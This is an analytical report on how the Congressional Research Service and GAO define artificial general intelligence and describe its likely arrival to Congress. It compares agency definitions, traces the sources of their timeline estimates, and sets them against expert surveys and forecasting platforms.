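# How the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office describe future AI capability to Congress, 2023 to 2026

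## The two offices, their products and what counts as a forecast

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are nonpartisan agencies that work for the United States Congress. CRS, part of the Library of Congress, writes briefings and analyses for members and their staff. GAO audits federal programs and, since 2002, has also assessed new technologies. Both have published dozens of products on artificial intelligence (AI). Many deal with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. A smaller part of this writing discusses what AI systems will be able to do in later years and whether or when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs across the range of human cognitive tasks.

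Few members of Congress have a professional background in science or technology. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that studies how government works, found that most members rely on their staff and on agencies such as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for help with technical policy. But the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to NAPA findings reported in CRS's April 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

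### How CRS works

By law, staff of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) assist only members of Congress, committees and their aides. In 2020 it employed about 600 people, some 320 of them analysts and attorneys. CRS describes them as shared staff who examine all sides of an issue and present the impact of policy alternatives. They do not recommend one. The 2020 history is a fair example of this approach. It draws on hearing transcripts, committee reports and think-tank studies, lists the advantages and disadvantages of several ways for Congress to get advice on technology, and leaves the choice open, even though one option would have enlarged CRS.

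Most CRS work takes hours, days or weeks, but the longer reports take several months. Analysts begin most reports on their own initiative and some at the request of congressional staff, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on the independent archive EveryCRSReport.com.

According to the 2020 history, one former CRS employee complained that the service had weakened its analysis by moving from nonpartisan advice to mere neutrality, and another called it risk-averse. These complaints concern CRS as a whole and predate the boom in generative AI. But if they are right, CRS analysts would probably be more willing to pass on other people's forecasts than to make their own.

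### How GAO came to assess technology

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and a full report generally took 18 months or longer. Critics said OTA was slow and duplicated others' work. In 1995 Congress cut off its funding but left its founding statute in force.

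Some members expected CRS and GAO to take over OTA's work. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to giving OTA's functions to CRS because it believed a merger would harm CRS, which has never received a mandate to assess technologies. GAO took on the work gradually. In 2001, Congress directed it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot assessment. GAO chose border biometrics as the topic and consulted 35 outside experts. It set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), in January 2019, and by April 2020 GAO had published a total of 16 assessments. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of its services to Congress, reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and was projected to have 175 in 2025, with 32 technology assessments since 2019.

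GAO staff can interview officials, request records and data, convene experts and sometimes run tests, which are means that CRS analysts mostly lack. For one audit they bought 12 prenatal supplements and had a laboratory check the contents, and 11 did not fully match their labels. GAO also makes recommendations. It made 35 to 19 agencies in a December 2023 audit of AI at major federal agencies. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its auditors interviewed agency officials about the difficulty of buying AI and urged agencies to collect the lessons. In technology assessments GAO offers policy options instead, after review by federal agencies and outside experts. These powers suit questions about the present. No laboratory can test a claim about AI in 2030, so for such claims GAO depends on the people it asks.

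Estimating when a technology will arrive is part of a separate task that NAPA called horizon scanning. This task produces reports of 20 to 60 pages on issues that might arise, with estimated timeframes. NAPA wrote in 2019 that no agency expressly claimed responsibility for producing such reports for Congress. GAO issued its first *On the Horizon* report in November 2024 and wrote a few months later that future ones "could focus on the long-term future of AI."

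As of 2020, GAO's technology assessments rested on guidance in appropriations reports and had no authority in statute. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that still needs sponsors, would authorize STAA and make it a permanent part of GAO. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that five House members introduced a bill on October 29, 2026, to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology, with horizon scanning among its duties. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills failed in earlier Congresses.

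### Product types

| Office | Product | Usual length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | Report | Several pages to more than 100 | Full treatment of a policy issue |
| CRS | In Focus | 2 pages | Executive-level briefing |
| CRS | Insight | 1,000 words or less | Fast-moving or narrow issue |
| CRS | Legal Sidebar | 1,000 words or less | Short legal analysis |
| CRS | Infographic | A chart or diagram | Visual explanation |
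| GAO | Technology assessment | Usually dozens of pages | How a technology works, its effects, policy options |
| GAO | Science & Tech Spotlight | 2 pages | Quick account of an emerging technology |
| GAO | Audit report | Varies, often dozens of pages | Evaluation of federal programs, with recommendations |

*Innovations in Support and Products* (Taylor, 2023), a set of slides by a CRS official, gives the limits on the short CRS forms. In 2022, CRS staff produced 282 new In Focus papers, 279 new reports, and 431 Insights and Legal Sidebars. The Library of Congress describes an Insight as "short-form analysis on fast moving or more focused issues" (quoted in infoDOCKET, *More Types of Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports Added to Official Congress.gov*, 2019).

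GAO staff typically finish a spotlight in three months. They often choose the subjects of technology assessments themselves, but Congress requests most audits or requires them by law.

### The AI products on the two lists

CRS catalogues its own work on AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (R48909, 2026). The November 20, 2026, edition has 75 entries in 12 categories, counting a video and its podcast version as one entry.

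| Category in R48909 | Entries | In Focus | Reports | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overview: technology and regulation | 13 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Generative AI | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Biological sciences | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Defense and national security | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Economics and labor | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Elections | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Finance | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
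| Health care | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Patents and intellectual property | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right of publicity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 27 | 19 | 29 |

The 29 entries in the last column are 13 videos, 8 Legal Sidebars, 7 Insights and an infographic that gives a taxonomy of AI terms. More than half of the catalogue (42 entries) is In Focus papers, Insights and Legal Sidebars, which leave an author little room to explain a survey or a disputed projection. The catalogue credits Laurie Harris on at least 11 entries and Kelley Sayler on at least 8, so two analysts' choice of words affects many of the entries.

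No title on the list contains the words "AGI," "superintelligence" or "timelines." The closest are probably "Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence," on an executive order, and "DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence," on a Chinese developer. The categories follow the subjects Congress legislates on, and none covers the future course of the technology. But titles are a weak guide to contents, because an overview with a plain title can still define general AI or mention a date. R48909 also leaves out CRS products that discuss AI only briefly.

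GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), testimony from January of that year, contains a comparable but shorter selection of 15 titles under five themes: cybersecurity and privacy, AI opportunities and challenges, federal research and management, the federal workforce, and defense and law enforcement. Most concern how agencies use, buy or staff for AI. Again, no title mentions AGI, superintelligence or timelines. At the time, GAO counted nearly 50 AI products since 2018. By March 2025 it counted more than 60 reports and other publications, but this total is approximate because elsewhere in the same 2025 document GAO gives "over 60" as the number of audits alone. The 2025 count included eight STAA technology assessments on AI, five spotlights and two question-and-answer reports on generative AI. Later work includes the 2026 audit of AI purchases and GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on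 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy.

### Four ways to handle a forecast

A capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, with or without a date or a probability. An arrival date is a narrower kind of forecast that gives the year or period by which a source expects a stated level of AI, such as AGI, to exist. Projections of job losses or electricity demand are forecasts of AI's effects, and they rest on assumptions about capability that an author may not state.

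An analyst at CRS or GAO can do four things with a capability forecast. The italicized sentences below are invented, as are the survey and company in them.

The analyst can make the forecast in the agency's own voice: *By 2030, AI systems will be able to carry out most routine office work without supervision.* The agency is then responsible for the claim, and readers can later check whether it came true.

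Or the analyst can cite a survey or a published forecast: *In a survey of 800 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AGI by 2045, and a quarter expected it after 2080.* The agency then vouches only that it reported the survey correctly. A good citation also shows how widely the answers varied, which a phrase like "some experts expect" leaves out.

A third option is to quote a company: *The developer's chief executive has said that its models will outperform most programmers within two years.* Such a sentence can accurately report what the executive said. The executive may know things that outsiders do not, but also has products to sell and investors to persuade, so the reader needs to know whose forecast it is and whether anyone independent shares it.

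Finally, the analyst can describe only what a system does at the time of writing, as in *Generative AI can write text and computer code, but it sometimes produces errors.* This is not a forecast, optimistic or sceptical, though a hurried reader may assume that today's limits will last. One product can contain all four kinds of statement, so this report classifies individual sentences before it classifies the whole paper.

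### One number, many versions

CRS keeps a product's number the same when it revises the product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*, staff mark a product "Updated" and give it a new version number when they change any of the content. A product marked "Archived" was current on its publication date and has not been updated since. R48909 reflects this practice. It lists the entries in each category by date, apparently with the newest first, and IF11105, a defense primer on emerging technologies, is first in its category, above IF13336. Its number is more than two thousand lower, so it is most likely an old paper that was recently revised.

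A quotation from an In Focus paper therefore needs the version's date as well as the paper's number. A reader who looks up IF12426, the overview of generative AI, by number alone will find the latest text, which may no longer contain the quoted sentence. According to a library catalogue record for one Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, the CRS site gives access to all versions published since 2018. Ferguson (2025) explained in *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov* that the collection has been on Congress.gov since March 2025, where readers can filter it by date and status.

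Unlike CRS, GAO usually issues a new product with its own number when it returns to a subject. Its generative AI spotlight of June 2023 is GAO-23-106782, and its AI agents spotlight of September 2025 is GAO-25-108519. An outdated GAO statement about AI therefore tends to remain in the original product, whereas CRS may have replaced one without any sign of the change in the current text. To show that a CRS paper contains no forecast, someone has to read a dated version in full, and the finding applies only to that version.

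## How the products define general AI, and where the term is missing

Whether general AI is near, distant or already here depends partly on how it is defined. CRS analysts defined it in at least five products between 2017 and 2024, using three different tests. CRS's 2025 glossary of AI terms has no entry for general AI.

### Three CRS tests

In the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (In Focus IF10608, 2017), Laurie Harris contrasted narrow or "weak" AI, which developers tailor to particular tasks, with general or "strong" AI, meaning "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks." She also summarized a history of the field by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. In that history, programmers wrote rules by hand in the 1980s, and from about 2000 systems learned statistical patterns from large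 datasets. DARPA expected a later wave of systems to learn and reason as they encountered new tasks, which Harris described as "moving towards general AI."

She kept almost the same definition in her May 2021 Congressional Research Service report, *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (R46795). She added that some researchers expected to reach general AI by refining existing machine learning, while others thought it would take a new breakthrough. Most analysts thought general AI was decades away, according to the 2017 paper, and a decade or longer away, according to the 2021 report. Neither definition specifies how many tasks make up a "range" or how well a system must do them, so a system could meet either definition and still do every task worse than a person.

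The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Kelley Sayler, R45178, 2019) sets a higher standard, defining general AI as systems "capable of human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks." The definition does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist.

Sayler changed the test again in the February 2024 version of *Emerging Military Technologies* (R46458), which divides AI into narrow AI, general AI and artificial superintelligence. The report says general AI systems would perform a broad range of tasks, "including those for which they were not specifically trained." This definition is based on versatility and no longer compares AI with humans. For superintelligence, the report uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to think far better than humans in "virtually all domains of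 interest." It adds that neither general AI nor superintelligence exists yet and that both may never exist.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), an In Focus paper (IF11105) that Sayler revised that November, repeats her definition of general AI but loosens the one for superintelligence, which now only has to "exceed human-level cognition across most tasks." A machine slightly better than people at 51% of tasks would meet this definition but fall far short of Bostrom's. The primer does not explain the change. CRS revised it again in January 2026. That version still contrasts narrow AI with hypothetical AGI and superintelligence, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), a trade-press article.

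CRS papers also differ in how they define AI itself. An August 2023 overview describes AI, much as Harris did in 2017, as computerized systems that work in ways people commonly think require intelligence. Sayler's two 2024 papers instead report that policymakers generally mean a computer system "capable of human-level cognition." Read literally, that definition would exclude most narrow AI, including spam filters, which can meet the 2023 description.

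Sayler also wrote in 2024 that the U.S. government has no official definition of AI. Yet Harris's 2021 report quotes a definition from a December 2020 law and mentions an earlier one in the defense authorization act for 2019. That act also told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019, but Aftergood (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* that this did not happen. Sayler may mean that no single definition binds the whole government, but does not say so.

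### The taxonomy of 2025

Harris, Wells and Madrid (2025) defined eight terms in the infographic *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy* (IG10077): AI, expert systems, robotics, machine learning, deep learning, natural language processing, generative AI and general-purpose AI models. They did not include AGI, general AI, narrow AI or superintelligence, although Harris had defined general AI twice before. They made the infographic because Congress often asks which terms to define in legislation and how the terms relate, and they cautioned that the definitions are "evolving and still under debate." AGI may be missing because it is a level of performance, while most of the entries describe how engineers build a system or what it produces.

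CRS's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, from February 2026, refers readers to the taxonomy for AI terms. But the taxonomy has no entry for AI agents either, and the paper takes its definition from IBM, which sells AI products.

The November 2026 catalogue from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) still lists the taxonomy among its overviews. It omits Harris's 2017 paper, her 2021 report and R45178, but includes the defense primer and *Emerging Military Technologies*, so a member who wants a CRS definition of general AI may have to look under defense. The term does not appear in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a CRS paper of July 9, 2026, about an executive order on the most capable models. The order does not define "covered frontier model".

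### GAO's self-driving car

In 2020, a GAO web page divided AI into narrow applications, such as chatbots, and "general systems that reason like a human across a range of contexts." Its example of a general system was a self-driving car.

GAO's use of self-driving cars as an example of general AI contradicts CRS. Harris listed self-driving cars among AI's applications in 2017 and classed all AI of the time as narrow, and Sayler put autonomous vehicles among the military uses of narrow AI. GAO's choice of the word "contexts" may explain the difference. A self-driving car has to cope with varied contexts, such as rain, roadworks and children running into the street, but it performs only one task and cannot, for example, draft a letter. If GAO's example were right, companies would already have been testing general AI on public roads in 2020. The page was a brief introduction for the public,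 so the example may be a slip.

### General-purpose AI is not AGI

Harris, Wells and Madrid use "general-purpose AI models," also called foundation models, for generative models that learn from large amounts of varied data and that developers can adapt to many uses. The term implies no particular level of skill, so a small model that makes frequent mistakes can still be general-purpose. Calling a system AGI, by contrast, is a claim about how well it performs, usually compared with people.

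General-purpose AI and AGI have similar names, so readers can confuse them. They may conclude that AGI has arrived when they hear that companies already sell general-purpose AI. They may also dismiss a bill on general-purpose AI as being about a hypothetical machine, when it would apply to chatbots that constituents use every day.

The older CRS division of AI into narrow and general has no obvious place for a chatbot that translates, summarizes testimony and writes code. In 2021 Harris described current AI as narrow and gave spam filters, voice assistants, lending decisions and search results as examples. The chatbot does not fit with these because nobody tailored it to one task, but calling it general AI suggests that it can do whatever a person can. The taxonomy has a name for such a system but does not explain how that name relates to "narrow" and "general".

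### The Commission's definition

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, put AGI at the center of its annual report in November 2024. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the report's leading recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Burgan, a reporter at MeriTalk, wrote that the Pentagon would give AI programs a "DX Rating," which gives them top priority for funding and resources, and that Congress would grant the executive branch broad multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Two commissioners discussed the plan with Axios (2025) the following February.

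The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task." The second standard is higher, since a system that equalled an ordinary adult in every domain would meet only the first. It makes the definition stricter than any CRS definition of general AI and close to Bostrom's superintelligence. The definition is even stricter than the CRS primer's definition of superintelligence, which requires better-than-human performance on most tasks rather than all.

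*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a Commission staff paper, restated the definition and distinguished it from a Chinese term that translators render as "general AI" or "AGI." In Chinese documents, the term refers to broadly capable AI without equating it with human intelligence, and Chinese policy ties it to aims such as higher manufacturing productivity. "General AI" therefore means different things in a CRS defense paper and a translated Chinese plan. The distinction also weakens one possible argument for the Commission's race, because heavy Chinese investment in "general AI" is not in itself evidence that China is trying to build what the Commission calls AGI.

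### One car, two models and eight definitions

The table below applies eight definitions to a self-driving car, GPT-4 (which OpenAI released in March 2023), and a leading language model of late 2026. Three come from *AGI*, a short brief by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The brief cites OpenAI's 2018 charter and a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers set out five levels of AGI, beginning with "Emerging AGI." METR's own definition requires expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects that last months.

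CRS and GAO made their own classifications of self-driving cars, and the DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. The other classifications are literal readings of the definitions, and a reader could dispute several of them.

| Source | Test | Self-driving car | GPT-4 | Leading model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 and 2021 | Intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
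| Congressional Research Service, 2019 | Human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Sayler, 2024 | Broad range of tasks, including some without specific training | No | Arguably | Yes |
| GAO, 2020 | Reasons like a human across a range of contexts | Yes | Doubtful | Arguably |
| Google DeepMind, 2023, lowest level | Matches unskilled humans in non-physical tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
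| OpenAI, 2018 | Highly autonomous, outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | No | Probably not |
| METR | Automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level | No | No | Probably not |
| U.S.-China Commission, 2024 | Surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task | No | No | No |

GPT-4 could translate, write code and answer exam questions, so it behaved intelligently across a range of cognitive tasks, as in Harris's definition. It also handled many requests that nobody had specifically trained it for, although its training text arguably contained examples of almost everything. Yet eleven months after its release, Sayler wrote that general AI did not exist. She was presumably still applying the human-level standard from R45178, even though her new definition omitted it.

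There is a much stronger case that a leading model of late 2026 meets the human-level standard. According to Luong, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached gold-medal performance in 2025 on questions from that year's International Math Olympiad, which very few adults could do. METR's test is harder to pass, because skill at mathematics does not show whether a model can run a project for months without help. OpenAI's test covers all economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Under the Commission's wording, a model is not AGI if the best human still outperforms it at even one task. Two people who agree about what the model can do could therefore disagree about whether it is AGI if they use different definitions.

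### Should CRS define the term?

CRS has good reasons to leave AGI out of a glossary. Choosing one of these definitions almost amounts to deciding whether AGI exists, and an agency that recommends no policies might reasonably avoid that. In her 2021 report, Harris cited research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggesting that different definitions of AI research can lead to significantly different conclusions, including about forecasts of its applications.

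The definitions of AGI are also poorly suited to legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Harris, describes a trade-off in drafting a definition of AI, which should be broad enough to stay useful as the technology changes but narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects. Harris's own definition of AGI would cover most chatbots, while the Commission's would probably cover no existing system.

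People also disagree about what AI means, but CRS still defines it. In the 2025 report, Harris gave the definition in federal law and one from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, and noted that no single definition is widely accepted. METR described several rival definitions of AGI in about a page before choosing one. CRS could describe them without endorsing any, which would probably be more useful to a member of Congress than offering no definition.

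Members of Congress already hear the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) at forums and hearings. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a forum on AGI in the Capitol in September 2025, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and called its rogue machines a form of AGI. In written testimony for an April 2026 hearing, Chan referred to "the race to AGI" and linked to IBM's web page on the term. CRS also used a definition from IBM in its paper on AI agents.

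At the 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act." *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes him as saying the bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to humans. Such a bill would cover chatbots that millions of people already use if it adopted Harris's definition. Under the Commission's definition, it would probably cover no existing systems, and developers could argue for years that their systems still fell short at some task.

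The Commission's program would have the same problem once Congress had to fund it. Its goal has already been met if AGI is defined as Harris defines it, because an American company had built such a system by 2023. Under the Commission's own definition, the program could not finish until a machine was at least as good as every human expert at everything.

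## What the products say about when general AI will arrive, and whether they cite surveys

Between 2017 and 2021, analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) told Congress variously that general AI was decades away, many decades away, and a decade or longer away. They cited no surveys for these estimates, although researchers had published surveys on the question since at least 2014. The general overview of August 2023 has no estimate. In two defense papers from 2024, Kelley Sayler wrote only that general AI may never exist.

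| Date | CRS paper | When general AI would arrive | Whose view | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | IF10608, overview | Unlikely for decades | Most analysts | None |
| November 2019 | R45178, defense | Many decades away | Experts generally | White House report, 2016 |
| November 2020 | R45178, defense | Many decades away | Experts generally | Pentagon guide, 2020, probably by mistake |
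| May 2021 | R46795, overview | Unlikely for a decade or longer | Most analysts | None |
| August 2023 | R47644, overview | No estimate | | |
| February 2024 | R46458, defense | May never exist | CRS itself | Book by Nick Bostrom, 2014 |
| November 2024 | IF11105, defense | May never exist | CRS itself | None |

### How the estimates changed

Laurie Harris wrote in the Congressional Research Service's October 2017 overview that general AI was "unlikely to occur for decades, according to most analysts." In her May 2021 report for the agency, she wrote that most analysts thought it "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer." Read literally, the first estimate made general AI unlikely before about 2037, and the second before about 2031. Harris did not explain the change, but part of the reason may be the disagreement she reported in 2021 over whether existing methods could lead to general AI.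 If refining those methods is enough, general AI would not require a breakthrough that could take decades.

The defense analysts were more sceptical. In January 2019, the Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security already stated that "Experts generally agree that it will be many decades" before general AI arrives. Sayler kept that forecast in the November 2020 version, though she updated the figures next to it for venture capital for AI research, from $8 billion to $18.5 billion a year, and for the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending, from $927 million to $2.5 billion. Six months later, Harris's report gave an estimate of "a decade or longer." One of its first footnotes refers readers to Sayler's report for national security, though that report gives a much later date for the same technology.

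Harris's August 2023 overview, also from the Congressional Research Service, covers the release of ChatGPT and the history of the field since the 1950s. The 12-page report has nothing on when general AI will arrive, but its footnotes refer readers to the 2021 report and the defense report, which contain the two older estimates. Harris may have dropped the sentence on timing because expert opinion was hard to summarize a few months after GPT-4 came out. Later overviews, such as IF12426 on generative AI, may still include it.

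Sayler wrote in both 2024 papers that general AI and superintelligence "do not yet—and may never—exist." Army Recognition mentioned no arrival date in its account of the January 2026 revision of the defense primer.

Sayler kept the doubt about general AI but removed the timeframe. "May never exist" is a weaker claim than "many decades," and nobody can prove it wrong. It would have been true in 2024 even if a company had announced AGI in 2025. The agency also makes this claim in its own voice, whereas the earlier papers attributed their estimates to analysts or experts.

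The 2017 and 2021 estimates are already wrong if Harris's definition is read literally, because GPT-4 arguably met it in March 2023. The analysts she was summarizing almost certainly meant something closer to human-level performance, and by that standard the estimates could still prove right.

### Where the estimates came from

Harris gave no source for her estimate in 2017, and neither of her two sentences on general AI in the 2021 report has a footnote. Two-page In Focus papers often have no footnotes, but the 2021 report is long and has several on most pages.

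Sayler's defense report does have a footnote, which in the Congressional Research Service's November 2019 version cites pages 7 to 9 of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's National Science and Technology Council published that document in October 2016. The council wrote that general AI was at least decades away and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. The defense report changed "at least decades" to "many decades," a stronger claim, and attributed it to experts in general.

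By November 2020 the footnote in the Congressional Research Service report pointed to the wrong document. It reads "Ibid., pp. 7-9," which means the same source as the previous note, but Sayler had inserted a new note just above it, citing a guide to AI technology that Greg Allen wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The page numbers did not change, so this was most likely an editing slip.

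Harris may have relied on the same White House report. She listed it among recent federal publications in 2017, and in 2021 she adapted her description of AI from its page 6, one page before the passage that the defense report cites. If she relied on it for her estimate, all three estimates go back to one official summary of opinion from 2016, and the several CRS papers that put general AI far away do not independently confirm one another.

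One footnote leads indirectly to a survey. In 2024 Sayler referred readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for "a range of expert opinions" about general AI. The book includes the results of a survey that Bostrom ran with another philosopher, Vincent Müller. Those results were about ten years old by 2024 and predate the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT.

### What the surveys showed at the time

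Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Katja Grace and colleagues published a second survey in May 2017, five months before Harris's first estimate. They asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by about 2060. According to AIMultiple, a technology research company, Asian respondents expected AGI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

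Harris's statement that "most analysts" thought general AI "unlikely" by 2037 was a fair summary of the 2017 survey, in which the chance of arrival by then was well below 50%. It fits the earlier survey less well. If the median expert in that survey gave a 50% chance by 2040, the chance by 2037 was probably not much lower, and "unlikely" is a strong word for a chance that close to 50%.

The defense report's claim that experts "generally agree" was not fair, because their answers differed by 44 years depending on where they came from. Its "many decades" is consistent with a median of 2060, but not really with one of 2040, which was only about 20 years away.

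Harris's 2021 wording, by contrast, was so cautious that nearly everyone could accept it. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, from April 2020, reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had said AGI was nowhere close. It also reports that Richard Sutton, who was much more optimistic, gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. Harris's sentence was accurate, but a member of Congress could not learn from it whether experts mostly expected general AI in the 2030s or in the next century.

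The surveys also do not explain why Harris shortened her estimate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that worked on the 2017 survey, asked much the same question in 2022, and its 738 respondents again gave a 50% chance by about 2060. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked the question of researchers who had published in top AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. Harris's overview, which gave no estimate, had come out two months before that survey.

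### Citations of forecasts since 2023

Neither the August 2023 overview nor the November 2024 defense primer cites AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute or Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. They also do not cite the AI Futures Project, which publishes estimates of when AGI will arrive, or METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete.

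The lack of citations to forecasts in these two papers is weak evidence about CRS's attitude to forecasts. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, after both papers, so Harris and Sayler could not have cited them. The primer has no footnotes and lists only other CRS products as further reading. The 2023 overview is better evidence, because the 2022 AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus questions on general AI were available when Harris wrote it. She used Stanford University's annual AI Index to describe what AI systems could already do, but the overview gives no arrival date for general AI, so she had little reason to cite a survey of arrival dates.

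The finding covers only these two versions, not the rest of the CRS catalogue or GAO. GAO could also get such estimates itself by asking the experts it convenes for technology assessments to give dates and probabilities.

### What CRS could cite now

An analyst reporting expert opinion in late 2026 could use several sources besides the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and their estimates differ by more than 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert on its panel gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 2047. Metaculus has two questions on general AI, which use different tests for whether it has arrived. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the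 "first general AI system" in October 2032.

| Source | What has to exist | Who answered | Central estimate | Needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandkühler and colleagues, 2023 | Unaided machines that outperform humans at every task | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel | 2050 | Assumes arrival before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely |
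| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes several set tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 | Anyone can take part |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 | Anyone can take part |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the questions. A system could pass the tests for "weakly general AI" and still be a worse lawyer or engineer than most professionals, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, expect the Metaculus system in 2028 and the institute's version of AGI in 2050.

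The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and a median chance of 80% that it will. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of about 40% that AGI exists by 2050, though the medians of two separate answers do not combine exactly. A CRS paper would therefore overstate the experts' confidence if it gave 2050 as the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not.

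In the second half of her 2021 passage, Harris reported a split over existing methods but not its size, which surveys could also supply. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and AIMultiple reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and researchers at the companies scaling up these approaches might well have answered differently.

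Citing other polls would require more care. In the fall of 2023, a center at Elon University asked technologists, academics and policy specialists about AGI by 2040. *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024) reports that the 231 who answered were almost evenly split on whether there would be a scientific consensus by then that someone had achieved it. The center called the exercise nonscientific because it did not choose participants at random, so the even split may not hold for experts in general.

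The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts may be a closer match for the defense papers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the survey as a way to learn how people in national security think about AI timelines and the probability of losing control of AI systems. These respondents know the Pentagon better than most machine learning researchers, but many probably know less about how AI systems work.

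### A misleading year or no year

A median on its own can be very misleading. The combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every human occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. A CRS analyst could truthfully tell Congress that AI researchers expect machines to match people by the middle of this century, or that they expect full automation only in the next one.

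The spread of the forecast matters as much as the 2047 date, because it included a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. Many people would want to prepare for a 10% chance of a technology that could threaten national security, but a member who reads only "2047" may conclude that AGI is a problem for a later Congress.

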